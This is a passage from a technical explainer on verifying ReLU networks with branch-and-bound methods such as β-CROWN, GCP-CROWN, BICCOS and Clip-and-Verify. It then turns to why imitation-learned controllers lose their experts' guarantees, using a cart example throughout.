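Over the whole square, p + v ranges from −2 to 2, so the minimum is 2.5 − 2|β − 1/2|. At β = 0 this is 1.5, the plain CROWN result. The bound rises with β to 2.5 at β = 1/2, which corresponds to an upper limit of exactly 1 on the action, and a larger β loosens it again. The multiplier penalizes states outside the part, and at β = 1/2 those states no longer determine the minimum.

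A multiplier cannot help in the part with p + v ≥ 0. There the added term is −β(p + v), which gives

F ≥ 2.5 − (3/2 + β)(p + v) ≥ −0.5 − 2β.

The best choice is β = 0, and the limit on the action stays at 4, because the worst state for the linear function, p = v = 1, already satisfies the constraint.

In a deep network the split neuron may be in any layer. The backward pass reaches each layer with a coefficient on every neuron's input z, and β-CROWN adjusts these coefficients before going on. It subtracts β from the coefficient if the neuron is on in this part, and adds β if it is off. In the notation for the backward pass, a row of coefficients a becomes

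(a⁺D_low + a⁻D_up + βᵀS)W,

where S is a diagonal matrix with −1 for a neuron split on, +1 for one split off, and 0 for the rest. The pass otherwise runs as before, and for fixed β it has the same order of cost as CROWN. When it reaches the inputs, the lower limit on F has the form

max over β ≥ 0 of min over x of (a + Pβ)ᵀx + qᵀβ + c,

where a, P, q and c now depend on the weights, the pre-activation bounds and the slopes α. For a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε in every direction, the inner minimum has a closed formula:

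−ε‖a + Pβ‖₁ + (a + Pβ)ᵀx₀ + qᵀβ + c.

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. With the slopes fixed, this expression is concave in β, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. The verifier updates β and α in the same few steps and resets any negative β to zero. As before, it can stop early and the bound is still sound.

Wang and colleagues prove an equivalence with linear programming for the slopes α, and it also covers the multipliers β. With the best α and β and the same pre-activation bounds, β-CROWN gives the same bound as the linear program that includes the split constraints, without running a linear-programming solver.

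### When the search is complete

A ReLU network has a finite number of neurons, so neuron splitting cannot continue forever. Once every unstable neuron in a part is fixed as active or inactive, F is linear there, and β-CROWN with optimal multipliers gives its exact minimum over the states that match those choices. Wang and colleagues conclude that neuron splitting with β-CROWN is sound and complete.

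Neuron splitting with plain CROWN is not complete, and a lower limit for the cart shows why. Where both neurons are on, the action is exactly 2p + v, and nothing remains to relax or split. Its true minimum in that part is 0, at the centre of the track. Plain CROWN minimises 2p + v over the whole square and gets −3. A verifier that had to prove a limit of, say, −0.5 for this part would have no neurons left to split and still no answer. With multipliers 3/2 and 1/2,

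2p + v − (3/2)(p + v) − (1/2)(p − v) = 0

for every p and v, so the limit is exactly 0.

Multipliers also expose parts that contain no states. Suppose the cart's position ranges only from 0.2 to 1, with v still between −1 and 1. Both neurons are then unstable, but they cannot be off together, because their inputs add up to 2p, which is at least 0.4. If the verifier splits on both, one of the four parts is empty. With the same multiplier β on both constraints, the lower limit in that part is

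F ≥ 3.5 − v + β(p + v) + β(p − v) = 3.5 − v + 2βp ≥ 2.5 + 0.4β,

which grows without limit as β increases. The verifier can discard such a part as soon as its bound is positive. Before β-CROWN, complete verifiers based on bound propagation had to call a linear-programming solver to detect empty parts.

Input splitting has no such guarantee of finishing. Its bounds tighten as the boxes shrink, so if the smallest value of F is positive, sufficiently small boxes will prove it. If that value is exactly zero, the splitting can go on forever. This happens for the cart with a limit of 3, which the imitator reaches but never exceeds. Any box that includes the corner p = v = 1 also contains states where p − v has either sign, so the upper line for that neuron lies above zero at the corner. For a square box of side w, the upper bound on the action is 3 + w/2. No finite number of cuts brings it down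 to 3, whereas splitting on p − v did so at once. It therefore helps to leave a margin in the property when the verifier will split inputs.

### Speed against linear programming

Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with other complete verifiers on a benchmark from the 2020 competition. It consists of 100 robustness properties for each of three small image classifiers, with a time limit of one hour per property. Zhang and colleagues later ran their own extension of β-CROWN on the same properties. On the network that the benchmark labels "Base", the averages were:

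| Method | Seconds per property | Branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs with BaBSR splitting | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| *Fast and Complete* (bound propagation, splits not fully used) | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |
| Mixed-integer solver with α-CROWN's bounds | 336 | 8,523 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN (β-CROWN with cutting planes) | 4 | 2,581 | 0% |

The first and third rows show that β-CROWN was faster because it processed branches more quickly. It examined about 200 times as many branches in a twentieth of the time. When both verifiers used BaBSR, so that only the bounding method differed, β-CROWN still averaged about 2,250 branches per second, compared with fewer than one for the linear programs. On the benchmark's "Deep" network, it took 6 seconds, while the linear programs took 2,751.

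These figures describe the state of the field in 2021, and they slightly overstate bound propagation's advantage. The linear programs ran on CPUs while β-CROWN ran on GPUs, and most of the competing results came from earlier publications. The one-hour cap has the opposite effect, because a property that would have taken a day counts as an hour. The last row matters more today. GCP-CROWN finished every property and needed 80 times fewer branches than β-CROWN.

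### Cutting planes

GCP-CROWN borrows from mixed-integer programming, which optimises a linear function when some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU with input z and output y fits this format if it receives an on/off variable d, either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l(1 − d).

The constraints force y = 0 when d = 0 and y = z when d = 1. If d can also be fractional, they describe the triangle around the ReLU that earlier verifiers used. The cart's bound of 4 comes from a fractional value, d = 1/2 for the second neuron at p = v = 1.

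A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that every genuine solution satisfies and some of the fractional ones violate. For the cart's neuron outputs y₁ and y₂, one such inequality is

y₁ + y₂ ≤ p + 1.

The cut holds in all four regions of the square. If both neurons are on, it becomes 2p ≤ p + 1, which is true because p is at most 1. The separate upper lines give only y₁ + y₂ ≤ p + 2, because lines drawn around one neuron at a time cannot capture that these two neurons never both output 2. With the cut, action = y₁ + y₂ + v ≤ p + v + 1 ≤ 3, which is the exact maximum, so the proof needs no splits.

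GCP-CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, extends bound propagation to accept cuts, which can be any linear inequalities among neuron inputs, outputs and on/off variables from any combination of layers. Each cut gets its own multiplier, which the verifier optimises like β. The split constraints of β-CROWN are a special case of these cuts. A commercial mixed-integer solver, with its own branching switched off, finds the cuts on the CPU while branch-and-bound runs on the GPU and adds new cuts as they arrive. Most verifiers take the parts with the worst bounds first. When there are too many parts for one batch, GCP-CROWN takes the easiest first, which leaves time to find stronger cuts for the hard ones.

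The weakness is the external solver. On a large network it may not return a single cut before time runs out. BICCOS, which Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) present in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, obtains cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the property in the part where neurons 1 and 3 are both off. A counterexample, if there is one, must then have at least one of them on, so d₁ + d₃ ≥ 1 is a valid cut everywhere else in the search. Ordinary branch-and-bound would discard the proved part and learn nothing from it. In general, if the neurons in a set A were on and those in a set B were off, the cut is

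(sum of d over A) − (sum of d over B) ≤ |A| − 1,

where |A| is the number of neurons in A. Unlike an ordinary cut, it does remove real states, but only ones where the verifier has already proved the property.

A cut that involves many neurons excludes very little, so Zhou and colleagues strengthen it. They score each split on the path by its influence, drop those that seem unnecessary, and check whether the bound still proves the resulting larger part. In the cart example, the verifier proved the part where both neurons are on, which yields the cut d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1. But the condition p − v ≥ 0 was sufficient by itself, so the cut shrinks to d₂ = 0, meaning that any counterexample must have the second neuron off. BICCOS also grows many shallow trees before the main search to collect cuts, because different first splits can yield different cuts.

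*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) compares β-CROWN and BICCOS on the same hardware. On the oval22 benchmark, BICCOS verified 25 properties and β-CROWN verified 20. On two benchmarks with larger networks, where cuts from a mixed-integer solver were not available, BICCOS increased the number of verified properties from 119 to 121 and from 135 to 138. These gains are modest given that BICCOS was designed for such networks, though β-CROWN could already verify the easier properties there.

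### Mixed-integer programming for small networks

For a small network, α,β-CROWN can also give the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, which does its own branching. Before the solver starts, α-CROWN uses bound propagation to compute tight values for the limits l and u in the four inequalities above. If u is twice as large as it should be, y ≤ u·d allows much larger outputs at fractional d, and the solver has to branch more.

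Although the combination is old, it verified 15 of the 30 properties in the oval21 benchmark in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, four more than any tool in the 2021 competition. Much of this success came from the solver's cuts, which often settled a property with little branching. The result led Zhang and colleagues to develop GCP-CROWN, which verified 23. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the developers list the mixed-integer method for smaller networks only and note that some benchmarks require a licence for the commercial solver Gurobi.

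### Splitting curved operations

A ReLU has an obvious splitting point at zero, and splitting there removes its relaxation error completely. A tanh, a sine or a product has no such point, so the verifier has to choose a point s and consider the cases z ≤ s and z ≥ s, both of which still need bounding lines. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB for this purpose.

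The midpoint of the interval can be a poor place to split. For tanh on [0, 10], splitting at 5 leaves almost the whole bend in the first piece, while the curve rises by less than 0.0001 in the second, which hardly needed a separate bound. GenBaB optimises splitting points in advance and stores them in a lookup table, so choosing one during verification takes almost no time. It decides which operation to split by using linear bounds it already has to estimate the improvement. Because the method works on general computation graphs, Shi and colleagues could also apply it to AC optimal power flow, a problem in electrical power networks where much of the nonlinearity lies outside the neural network.

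The completeness argument for ReLU networks does not extend to networks with curved operations. A ReLU neuron needs at most one split on any path through the tree, but a curved operation can be split indefinitely, and its bounding lines get closer to the curve without ever matching it.

### Clip-and-Verify

Branch-and-bound as described so far uses a part's linear bound only to check whether the property is proved for the whole part. When it isn't, the same bound usually still proves the property for some of the part's states. Clip-and-Verify removes those states before the verifier continues.

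On the cart, the bound for the whole square was action ≤ p + v + 2. It leaves the property open, but it does prove it wherever p + v < 1.5. The undecided states form a small triangle in the corner, 1/32 of the square. Since neither p nor v exceeds 1, both must be at least 0.5 there. The smallest box around the triangle is therefore [0.5, 1] × [0.5, 1], and a fresh bound on that box gives

action ≤ 3(p + v)/2 + 1/4 ≤ 3.25.

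That proves the property without splitting. Zhou and colleagues apply the clipping just after a split, because each half can use the parent's bound on its own smaller box. If the verifier splits the cart's square at v = 0, clipping removes the whole lower half, where p + v is at most 1, and shrinks the upper half to the same corner box. The proof then needs two parts instead of the four needed with plain input splitting.

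This version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box once and then recalculates every neuron's limits from linear bounds already in memory. For one constraint, a formula gives the new box in a few operations per input. On a network with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, updating the limits this way took 0.3 seconds per part, while repeating the full bound propagation could take 10 seconds. The method also works with neuron splits, because a condition such as z ≥ 0 implies that z's linear upper bound is at least 0, which is a linear constraint on the inputs.

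Complete clipping does not round the remaining region up to a box. It computes a neuron's limits under the constraint itself, again with a multiplier. In the cart's triangle, for any β ≥ 0,

p − v ≤ p − v + β(p + v − 1.5).

The largest value of the right-hand side over the whole square is (1 + β) + |β − 1| − 1.5β. It falls from 2 at β = 0 to 0.5 at β = 1 and then rises, so p − v is at most 0.5. The graph of this expression against β is made of straight segments, so its optimum lies at one of the bends, where the coefficient of some input is zero. The verifier can sort the bends and find the best one without gradient steps. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a reported test, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, against 2.47 seconds for Gurobi, even with Gurobi limited to ten iterations. Complete clipping takes more computation than relaxed clipping, so on large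 networks the verifier applies it only to the neurons that seem most important.

Reducing the number of parts does not always reduce the running time. On lsnc, a benchmark of stability properties for neural controllers, complete clipping cut the number of parts by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but cut the running time by only 27%, from 115 to 84 seconds. In their entry in the 2025 competition report, the developers report savings of over 50% in both size and time on such problems. On another benchmark, nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of parts but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, while relaxed clipping reduced the time to 1,194 seconds.

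The benefit of clipping was clearest on the hardest control problems. Zhou and colleagues tried to verify the stability of neural controllers over large sets of states, with a three-day limit per task. For a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, α,β-CROWN without clipping ran out of time. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours after checking 2.6 billion parts of the set, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours after checking 1.1 billion. On a larger set of states, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

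## Why does a proof about the expert not cover its imitator?

The cart's imitator matches its expert exactly on the training data, and branch-and-bound proved that it never commands more than 3, but it still fails at the task. When the cart starts at rest at p = 0.5, the expert's law 2p + v makes it overshoot slightly to about −0.15 and then settle at 0. Under the imitator, the cart comes to rest at about p = −0.76, where it stays. A short proof shows that the expert always returns the cart to the centre, but the proof depends on the expert's formula, and the imitator has a different one.

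### What the expert's proof relies on

For a linear control law, the usual proof of stability is a quadratic Lyapunov function. One that works for the cart is

V = 7p² + 2pv + 3v²,

which is positive everywhere except at the centre. Since p′ = v and v′ = −action, it changes at the rate

V′ = 14pv + 2v² − (2p + 6v)·action.

The expert's action is 2p + v, which simplifies V′ to −4(p² + v²), so V keeps falling until the cart is at rest at the centre. This argument covers every state because the expert uses the same formula everywhere. The imitator's action is 0 when p is negative and v = 0, so V′ is 0 there and the argument fails.

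Model predictive control (MPC) needs a longer proof. In each state x₀, the controller looks for actions a₀, …, a_{N−1} that minimise

S(x₀, a₀) + … + S(x_{N−1}, a_{N−1}) + E(x_N),

where S is the cost of one step and E is a cost on the final state. The predicted states must follow the plant model and stay within their limits, and x_N must lie in a chosen terminal set around the target. The textbook proof has two parts:

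1. Recursive feasibility: if the problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step. Once the machine has moved to x₁, the rest of the old plan still respects every limit. It is one action short, so the designer completes it with a simple backup law that keeps the state inside the terminal set.
2. The optimal cost J is a Lyapunov function. The completed plan costs J(x₀) − S(x₀, a₀) plus the effect of the extra step, and the designer chooses E so that this effect is never positive. The new optimum can't cost more than the completed plan, so J(x₁) ≤ J(x₀) − S(x₀, a₀).

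Both parts of the proof reuse the rest of the previous plan. The imitator has no plan to reuse, because it maps each state to a single action, and its action in the next state, x₁, need not match the one MPC had planned there. The MPC solver also enforces the limits explicitly, whereas the network is only trained on examples of actions that respected them. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) states that an approximate MPC in general loses its guarantees of both stability and constraint satisfaction.

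Other experts need other kinds of proof. An engineer can check every entry in a lookup table because there are finitely many. A proof about a written program relies on its code. For example, if the last line reduces any command above 3.5 to 3.5, no command can exceed 3.5, whatever the rest of the program does. A network trained on the program's outputs has no such line. For a human expert, there is usually no proof, only a record of past performance.

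### How the cart gets stuck

The imitator agrees with the expert as long as p ≥ |v|. From rest at p = 0.5, the cart leaves this triangle after 0.55 time units, at p = 0.38 and v = −0.38. The neuron with input p + v then switches off, and the action becomes p, which acts like a spring without a damper. The cart swings through the centre and reaches p = −0.38 with v again at −0.38. The other neuron then switches off too, and the action becomes v, which acts like a damper without a spring, so the cart rolls another 0.38 and stops at −0.76.

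Every state with p ≤ 0 and v = 0 is an equilibrium of this closed loop, because the imitator's command is zero there. If the cart starts from rest beyond p = 0.66, it rolls past p = −1 and leaves the range the verifier's proof covers. If it starts from rest at p = 0.5, it stays inside that range, and its commands stay within the verified limit throughout.

The network is large enough for the task. With the same two neurons and the same direct connection,

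2·ReLU(p) − 2·ReLU(−p) + v

equals the expert's law everywhere. Its training loss is also zero, so training had no reason to prefer it to the imitator that gets stuck.

### What a small training loss leaves open

A guarantee has to cover the worst case, but training loss is an average. If a network has a mean squared error of 0.0001 over 10,000 demonstrations, it could still be off by a full unit on one of them. Alsmeier and colleagues trained two small networks to imitate an MPC that balances a pendulum. In both, the largest error on the training points was an outlier.

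The data also come from the wrong states. Behaviour cloning records the states the expert visits, but once in use, the imitator visits the states its own actions lead to. This mismatch is called covariate shift. It would be easy to fix for the cart, because the expert also leaves the triangle after 0.55 time units, so longer recordings from a range of starting points would have included the missing states. But a good expert often stays close to its intended path for the whole recording. A driver who keeps to the middle of the lane never demonstrates how to get back from the edge. An engineer who can query the expert at any state could cover the state space with a grid, but the number of points grows quickly. Alsmeier and colleagues note that reducing the spacing by a factor γ takes about γⁿ times as many points for n state variables. With the ten variables of the Mini Wheelbot, halving the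 spacing multiplies the data by about 1,000.

Finally, a controller's error changes the plant's next state, and the imitator may be less accurate there. Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, regard this feedback as a key difference between imitation and ordinary supervised learning. When an image classifier mislabels a picture, the mistake doesn't affect which picture it gets next.

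### Compounding error and DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic bound on this effect, which comes from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. A task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the states that the expert visits, the imitator chooses a different action with probability ε. Then

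imitator's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε.

Until its first mistake, the imitator is in states that the expert would also have visited. The chance of a mistake within T steps is at most Tε. After a mistake, the imitator may be in unfamiliar states and incur the full cost at every remaining step, which adds up to at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T²ε. This bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of T, but it is weak for long tasks. For example, a controller that acts 100 times a second for ten seconds takes 1,000 steps. If it makes one mistake per thousand steps, T²ε is 1,000, which is the highest total cost possible.

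The same paper introduced DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which collects data in the states that the imitator reaches:

1. Train an imitator on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the imitator and record the states that it visits. In early rounds, the expert can take over some of the steps.
3. Ask the expert for its action in each recorded state, and add these pairs to the data.
4. Train again on all the data, and repeat. At the end, keep the imitator that does best on validation.

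For the cart, the first round would record the state p = −0.76, v = 0. The expert's action there is −1.52 and the imitator's is 0, so the training loss is no longer zero.

After enough rounds (roughly in proportion to rT), at least one of the imitators has an expected cost of at most

expert's expected cost + rTε + a constant.

Here r is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The error ε is now the smallest average error that any single policy could have achieved on the states visited in all the rounds. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, r is a small constant and the extra cost grows only linearly with T. If the expert cannot recover from some mistakes, r can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

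DAgger needs an expert that can supply an action for any state. MPC suits this because a computer can solve the optimisation offline for every recorded state. Human experts are less convenient, although Ross and colleagues used one for a racing game, where DAgger outperformed earlier methods. Their proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural network training generally doesn't have. The guarantee also covers only the expected cost, which would hardly change if the imitator got stuck from one starting state in a thousand.

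Later work improved the original bound without asking the expert for more labels. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) summarises the improvement in terms of the number of demonstrations, n. In the older analysis, the bound on the performance gap between imitator and expert grows as T²/n. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that using the log-loss instead reduces this to T/n (times a factor for the number of candidate policies) when the expert is deterministic. Compounding error is therefore fairly mild for choices from a short list, such as moves in a board game.

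### When actions are continuous

Motor commands are real numbers, and under these bounds a network that outputs 1.0001 when the expert outputs 1 has made a mistake. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, describe a problem in which the imitator can learn the expert's function to within about 1/n from n exact samples and still differ from it almost everywhere. The error rate ε is then 1, so the bound T²ε guarantees nothing. A useful bound for continuous control has to measure how far the imitator's actions are from the expert's.

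Measured this way, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even under favourable conditions. Simchowitz and colleagues make these assumptions:

- The expert is deterministic, and both the expert and the plant are smooth functions with bounded slopes.
- The plant is stable by itself and also under the expert's control. If two runs start at x₁ and y₁ and receive actions aₖ and bₖ, then for some C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1,

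  ‖x_{t+1} − y_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − y₁‖ + C(ρᵗ⁻¹‖a₁ − b₁‖ + … + ‖a_t − b_t‖),

  so the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially.
- The imitator is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added noise that doesn't depend on the state.
- The learner has n demonstrations. It does not know the plant and cannot experiment on it.

They then construct a family of tasks on which ordinary supervised learning achieves a small error εₙ on the expert's states. For every learning algorithm that returns imitators of this kind, the execution cost on at least one task in the family is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀεₙ, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator is. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

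The core of the proof is a pair of plants with two state variables, x and y, and two actions, a and b. With the free parameter in their construction set to 0.4, the pair is:

| | Next x | Next y | Expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 | 1.4x + 0.6y + a | −0.6x + 0.2y + b | a = −1.4x − 0.6y, b = 0.6x |
| Plant 2 | −0.9x + 0.6y + a | 0.2y + b | a = 0.9x − 0.6y, b = 0 |

Suppose every demonstration starts with x = 0. Both experts then command a = −0.6y and b = 0, x stays at zero, and y shrinks to a fifth at each step. The two data sets are identical, so the learner can't tell which plant produced them. A linear imitator that fits the data must use a = kx − 0.6y, but the data don't determine k. A small deviation in x is then multiplied at each step by 1.4 + k on plant 1 and by k − 0.9 on plant 2. It shrinks on plant 1 only if k is between −2.4 and −0.4, and on plant 2 only if k is between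 −0.1 and 1.9, so no k makes it shrink on both. The best compromise, k = −0.25, lets the deviation grow by 15% per step on either plant, which makes it about 1,000 times larger after 50 steps. Taking no action would be stable on both plants, but it would contradict the demonstrations.

If everything were linear and x started at exactly zero, there would be no deviation to amplify. The full construction therefore adds a second region of states, where the expert follows a nonlinear function that the learner can only approximate. The approximation error pushes x slightly away from zero.

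Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated such a system. The imitator controlled it worse as training went on, even though its validation loss fell, and random actions eventually did better than any of the learned controllers they tested. A falling validation loss is therefore no evidence that the closed loop is improving.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that such tasks exist, but not that a typical machine is one of them. It also covers only smooth imitators, and a ReLU network has kinks. Between its kinks, though, the network is linear and the argument about k applies.

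The assumption that matters most for verification is that the learner doesn't know the plant. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the imitator's own closed loop is stable, with constants C and ρ as above, and its slope is at most L, then

execution error ≤ C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) × error on the expert's states,

however long the task is. A learner who knew the plant could reject every imitator that fails to stabilise it. Someone who imitates an MPC has a plant model already, because the MPC could not have run without one. Someone who imitates a person often doesn't.

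The result is worse if the plant is unstable by itself, as a balancing robot is. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when such a plant has enough state variables, the error can grow as 2ᵀ, up to a ceiling, for any kind of imitator and any algorithm that learns only from the expert's trajectories.

### Conditions that restore a good bound

The best-known answer to this negative result is *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025), which shows that either of two common practices can prevent exponential growth.

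With action chunking, the imitator outputs a sequence of actions and carries it out without observing the state in between. It can't amplify a deviation it isn't reacting to, and in a stable plant the deviation dies out. Zhang and colleagues prove that the total squared distance from the expert's run is then at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, with no dependence on T. But the chunks have to be long enough for the deviation to shrink. On plant 1 with the actions held fixed, a deviation in x first grows by a factor of 1.66 and takes ten steps to fall below its initial size.

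Chunking fails if the plant is unstable by itself. In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it made the results much worse. It helped on robot arm tasks in which a low-level controller tracks the commanded positions, because the plant and that controller together form a stable system for the imitator to command. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) examines how the settings of such a controller affect the growth of imitation errors.

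The other practice is to add noise to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, but to record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the machine slightly off its path, so the data show how the expert recovers. On the pair of plants above, a small push in x is enough to reveal whether the expert responds with −1.4x or 0.9x. If the expert stabilises the plant, and the plant, expert and imitator are all smooth, the total squared error grows at most linearly with T, even when the plant is not stable by itself. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing noisy runs with clean ones, because noisy runs alone drift away from the path the imitator should learn. On HalfCheetah, the method did about as well as DAgger, although it collected all its data in one go.

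Data that vary in enough directions also help, even without deliberately added noise. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error grows only linearly with T if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out and the expert stabilises the plant. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) gives a clear version for imitators that are linear apart from a constant offset. If the variance of the expert's states is at least λ in every direction, and the root-mean-square imitation error along the expert's trajectories is ε, then the imitator's gain matrix (its coefficients on the state) differs from the expert's by at most ε/√λ. If this difference is small enough, the expert's stability argument also applies to the imitator. If the data barely vary in some direction, as with x in the pair of plants, λ is close to zero and the bound is too large to be useful.

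The cart's demonstrations vary in both p and v, so a linear imitator with zero training loss would have been identical to the expert. The ReLU imitator got stuck because its formula in the triangle does not determine its formula elsewhere. For a nonlinear network, the data must cover every region the machine may enter, not just every direction.

Cao and Xie consider imitators that round each action to one of finitely many values, as many robot models do. The rounding error grows only polynomially with T if the plant is stable under the expert and the expert's rounded policy is smooth in a probabilistic sense. With bounded slopes alone, errors can still compound exponentially.

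These results help an engineer decide how to collect data and train an imitator, but they do not certify any particular network. They bound an expected error, often with unspecified constants, and depend on assumptions that are hard to check on a real machine. Zhang and colleagues mention that MPC doesn't strictly satisfy their smoothness condition, and a ReLU imitator doesn't either.

### Where the imitator is easier to verify

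A proof about the action an MPC sends to the motor must also account for its solver, including when it stops and whether it found the best solution. An imitator is an explicit function, so a bound-propagation verifier can analyse it directly. If the expert is a person, there is no function to analyse, and the imitator may be the first controller for the task that anyone can prove something about.

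Yin and colleagues add a stability condition to the training problem for linear plants and trade imitation accuracy against the size of the region that the imitator provably stabilises. In one of their examples, the imitator may even have better local stability than the suboptimal expert it learned from. The network must also output zero at the target state, which they ensure by setting all its biases to zero. A small imitation loss alone would not ensure this. For example, if an imitator of the cart's expert commanded 2p + v + 0.1, the cart would come to rest at p = −0.05 instead of at the centre.

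## Can the expert's guarantee be recovered by bounding the imitation error?

An imitator that commands 2p + v + 0.1 moves the cart as the expert would if the actuator always added 0.1 to its command. Any imitator's action is likewise the expert's action plus some error. If the expert's proof holds for all errors up to some size, it also covers an imitator whose error stays within that size, and that bound is the only thing left to prove about the network.

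### The argument

Let f be the plant model, X a set of states and ε the tolerated error. The argument has two conditions:

1. The expert is robust. If the machine starts in X and moves according to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, expert(x_k) + d_k), it stays in X, respects its limits and ends up in a small set Z around the target. This holds for every sequence of disturbances d_k of size at most ε.
2. The error is small. At every state x in X, imitator(x) and expert(x) differ by at most ε.

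Suppose the imitator starts in X, and let d_k be its error at step k. Because the starting state is in X, d₀ is at most ε, and the next state is therefore also in X. The same argument applies at every later step, so the imitator's run is one of the disturbed runs that the expert's proof covers. Compounding error needs no separate treatment because the proof allows for a new error at every step.

Most experts don't meet the robustness condition without modification. The textbook proof for MPC assumes the machine goes exactly where the model predicts, and a small disturbance can take it to a state where the optimisation has no solution. The tolerance ε must also cover everything else that disturbs the action. If the actuator is off by up to 0.03, the network's error can be at most ε − 0.03.

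The small-error condition fails if the error exceeds ε at even one state in X, and X must contain every state the disturbed machine can reach.

Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee is weaker than the expert's, because the machine converges to the set Z and not to the target. The cart with the extra 0.1, for example, never settles at the centre.

### The cart's tolerance and its imitator's error

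With a disturbance d added to the expert's action, the Lyapunov function V = 7p² + 2pv + 3v² changes at the rate

V′ = −4(p² + v²) − (2p + 6v)d.

The square can't serve as X, since a cart at p = 1 that is still moving outwards leaves it. The largest region of the form V ≤ c inside the square is the ellipse V ≤ 20/7, which reaches |p| = 0.65 and |v| = 1. On its edge, V′ is negative for every d between −0.48 and 0.48, so the cart can't get out. If the disturbance is never larger than some ε below 0.48, the cart ends up in a copy of the ellipse scaled by ε/0.48. For the imitator with the extra 0.1, the cart ends up within 0.14 of the centre.

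The ReLU imitator's error follows from the identity ReLU(z) − z = ReLU(−z):

imitator − expert = ReLU(p + v) + ReLU(p − v) − 2p = ReLU(−p − v) + ReLU(v − p).

A verifier can bound this difference over the square in several ways:

| Method | Limits on the error |
|---|---|
| Bound each controller separately, then subtract | −4 to 6 |
| Bound both in one computation graph | 0 to 3 |
| The same, with splitting | 0 to 2 |

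The imitator's action lies between −1 and 3 and the expert's between −3 and 3. Both ranges are exact, but subtracting them gives a loose upper bound of 6 on the error. An error of 6 would require a state where the imitator commands 3 and the expert −3, and these commands occur at opposite corners of the square. Subtracting the ranges treats the two actions as independent, as interval arithmetic does with the two terms of x − x.

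In a joint graph, p and v feed both controllers, and the last node subtracts one action from the other. The backward pass collects the coefficients from both sides before it looks for the worst state. CROWN's upper limit for the imitator was p + v + 2, so the error is at most

(p + v + 2) − (2p + v) = 2 − p ≤ 3.

Splitting on the signs of p + v and v − p removes the remaining looseness in the bound. Where p + v ≥ 0, the error is ReLU(v − p), whose linear upper bound is at most 2. Where p + v ≤ 0, a second split on the sign of v − p leaves either −2p or −p − v, and both are at most 2. The bound of 2 is exact because the error equals 2 everywhere on the edge p = −1.

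The verifier can prove the lower limit of 0 without splitting if both lower lines have slope 1. With slopes of 0, it can only prove a lower limit of −2. Slopes of 0 gave the better lower limit on the action alone, so the verifier has to optimise the slopes again for each question.

An error of 2 far exceeds the expert's tolerance of 0.48. Within the ellipse the error still reaches 1.31, so the argument doesn't cover this imitator. That is the correct result, because the cart gets stuck. But exceeding the tolerance doesn't prove that a controller is bad. An imitator that commanded 4p + 2v, twice the expert's action, would have an error of up to 3 in the square and would bring the cart to rest about twice as fast.

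### An expert designed to tolerate error

An engineer who plans to imitate an MPC can design it to be robust from the start. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, choose ε first and then tighten the limits in the optimisation. For the k-th predicted step, they shrink the limits by the fraction

t(1 + r + r² + … + r^{k−1}),

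where t is proportional to ε and r < 1 describes how quickly a feedback law can pull two nearby trajectories together. Later steps get stricter limits, because an error now shifts everything that follows and the rest of the plan must still fit. The terminal set has to absorb whatever deviation is left at the end of the plan. If ε is too large for that, the engineer must pick a smaller one and start again.

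Their example is a chemical reactor with two state variables and one action, the coolant flow, which ranges from 0 to 2. They chose ε = 0.0051, about 0.25% of that range. With their values of t and r, the state limits shrink by about 27% by the end of the 180-step horizon. That is a large reduction for so small a tolerance, but an earlier robust design would have allowed an error of only 10⁻⁴¹ on the same reactor, which no training could achieve.

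Tube MPC, another robust design, plans as if the machine were undisturbed. A linear feedback law then keeps the real machine close to the plan, inside a "tube" whose cross-section is a set E. The plan must stay far enough within the limits to leave room for E on every side. Under disturbances of size up to ε, the real state converges to E around the target. To reach the target itself, the engineer can switch from the network to the linear law once the state is in E, but the guarantee then covers the two together, not the network alone.

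### Checking the error by sampling

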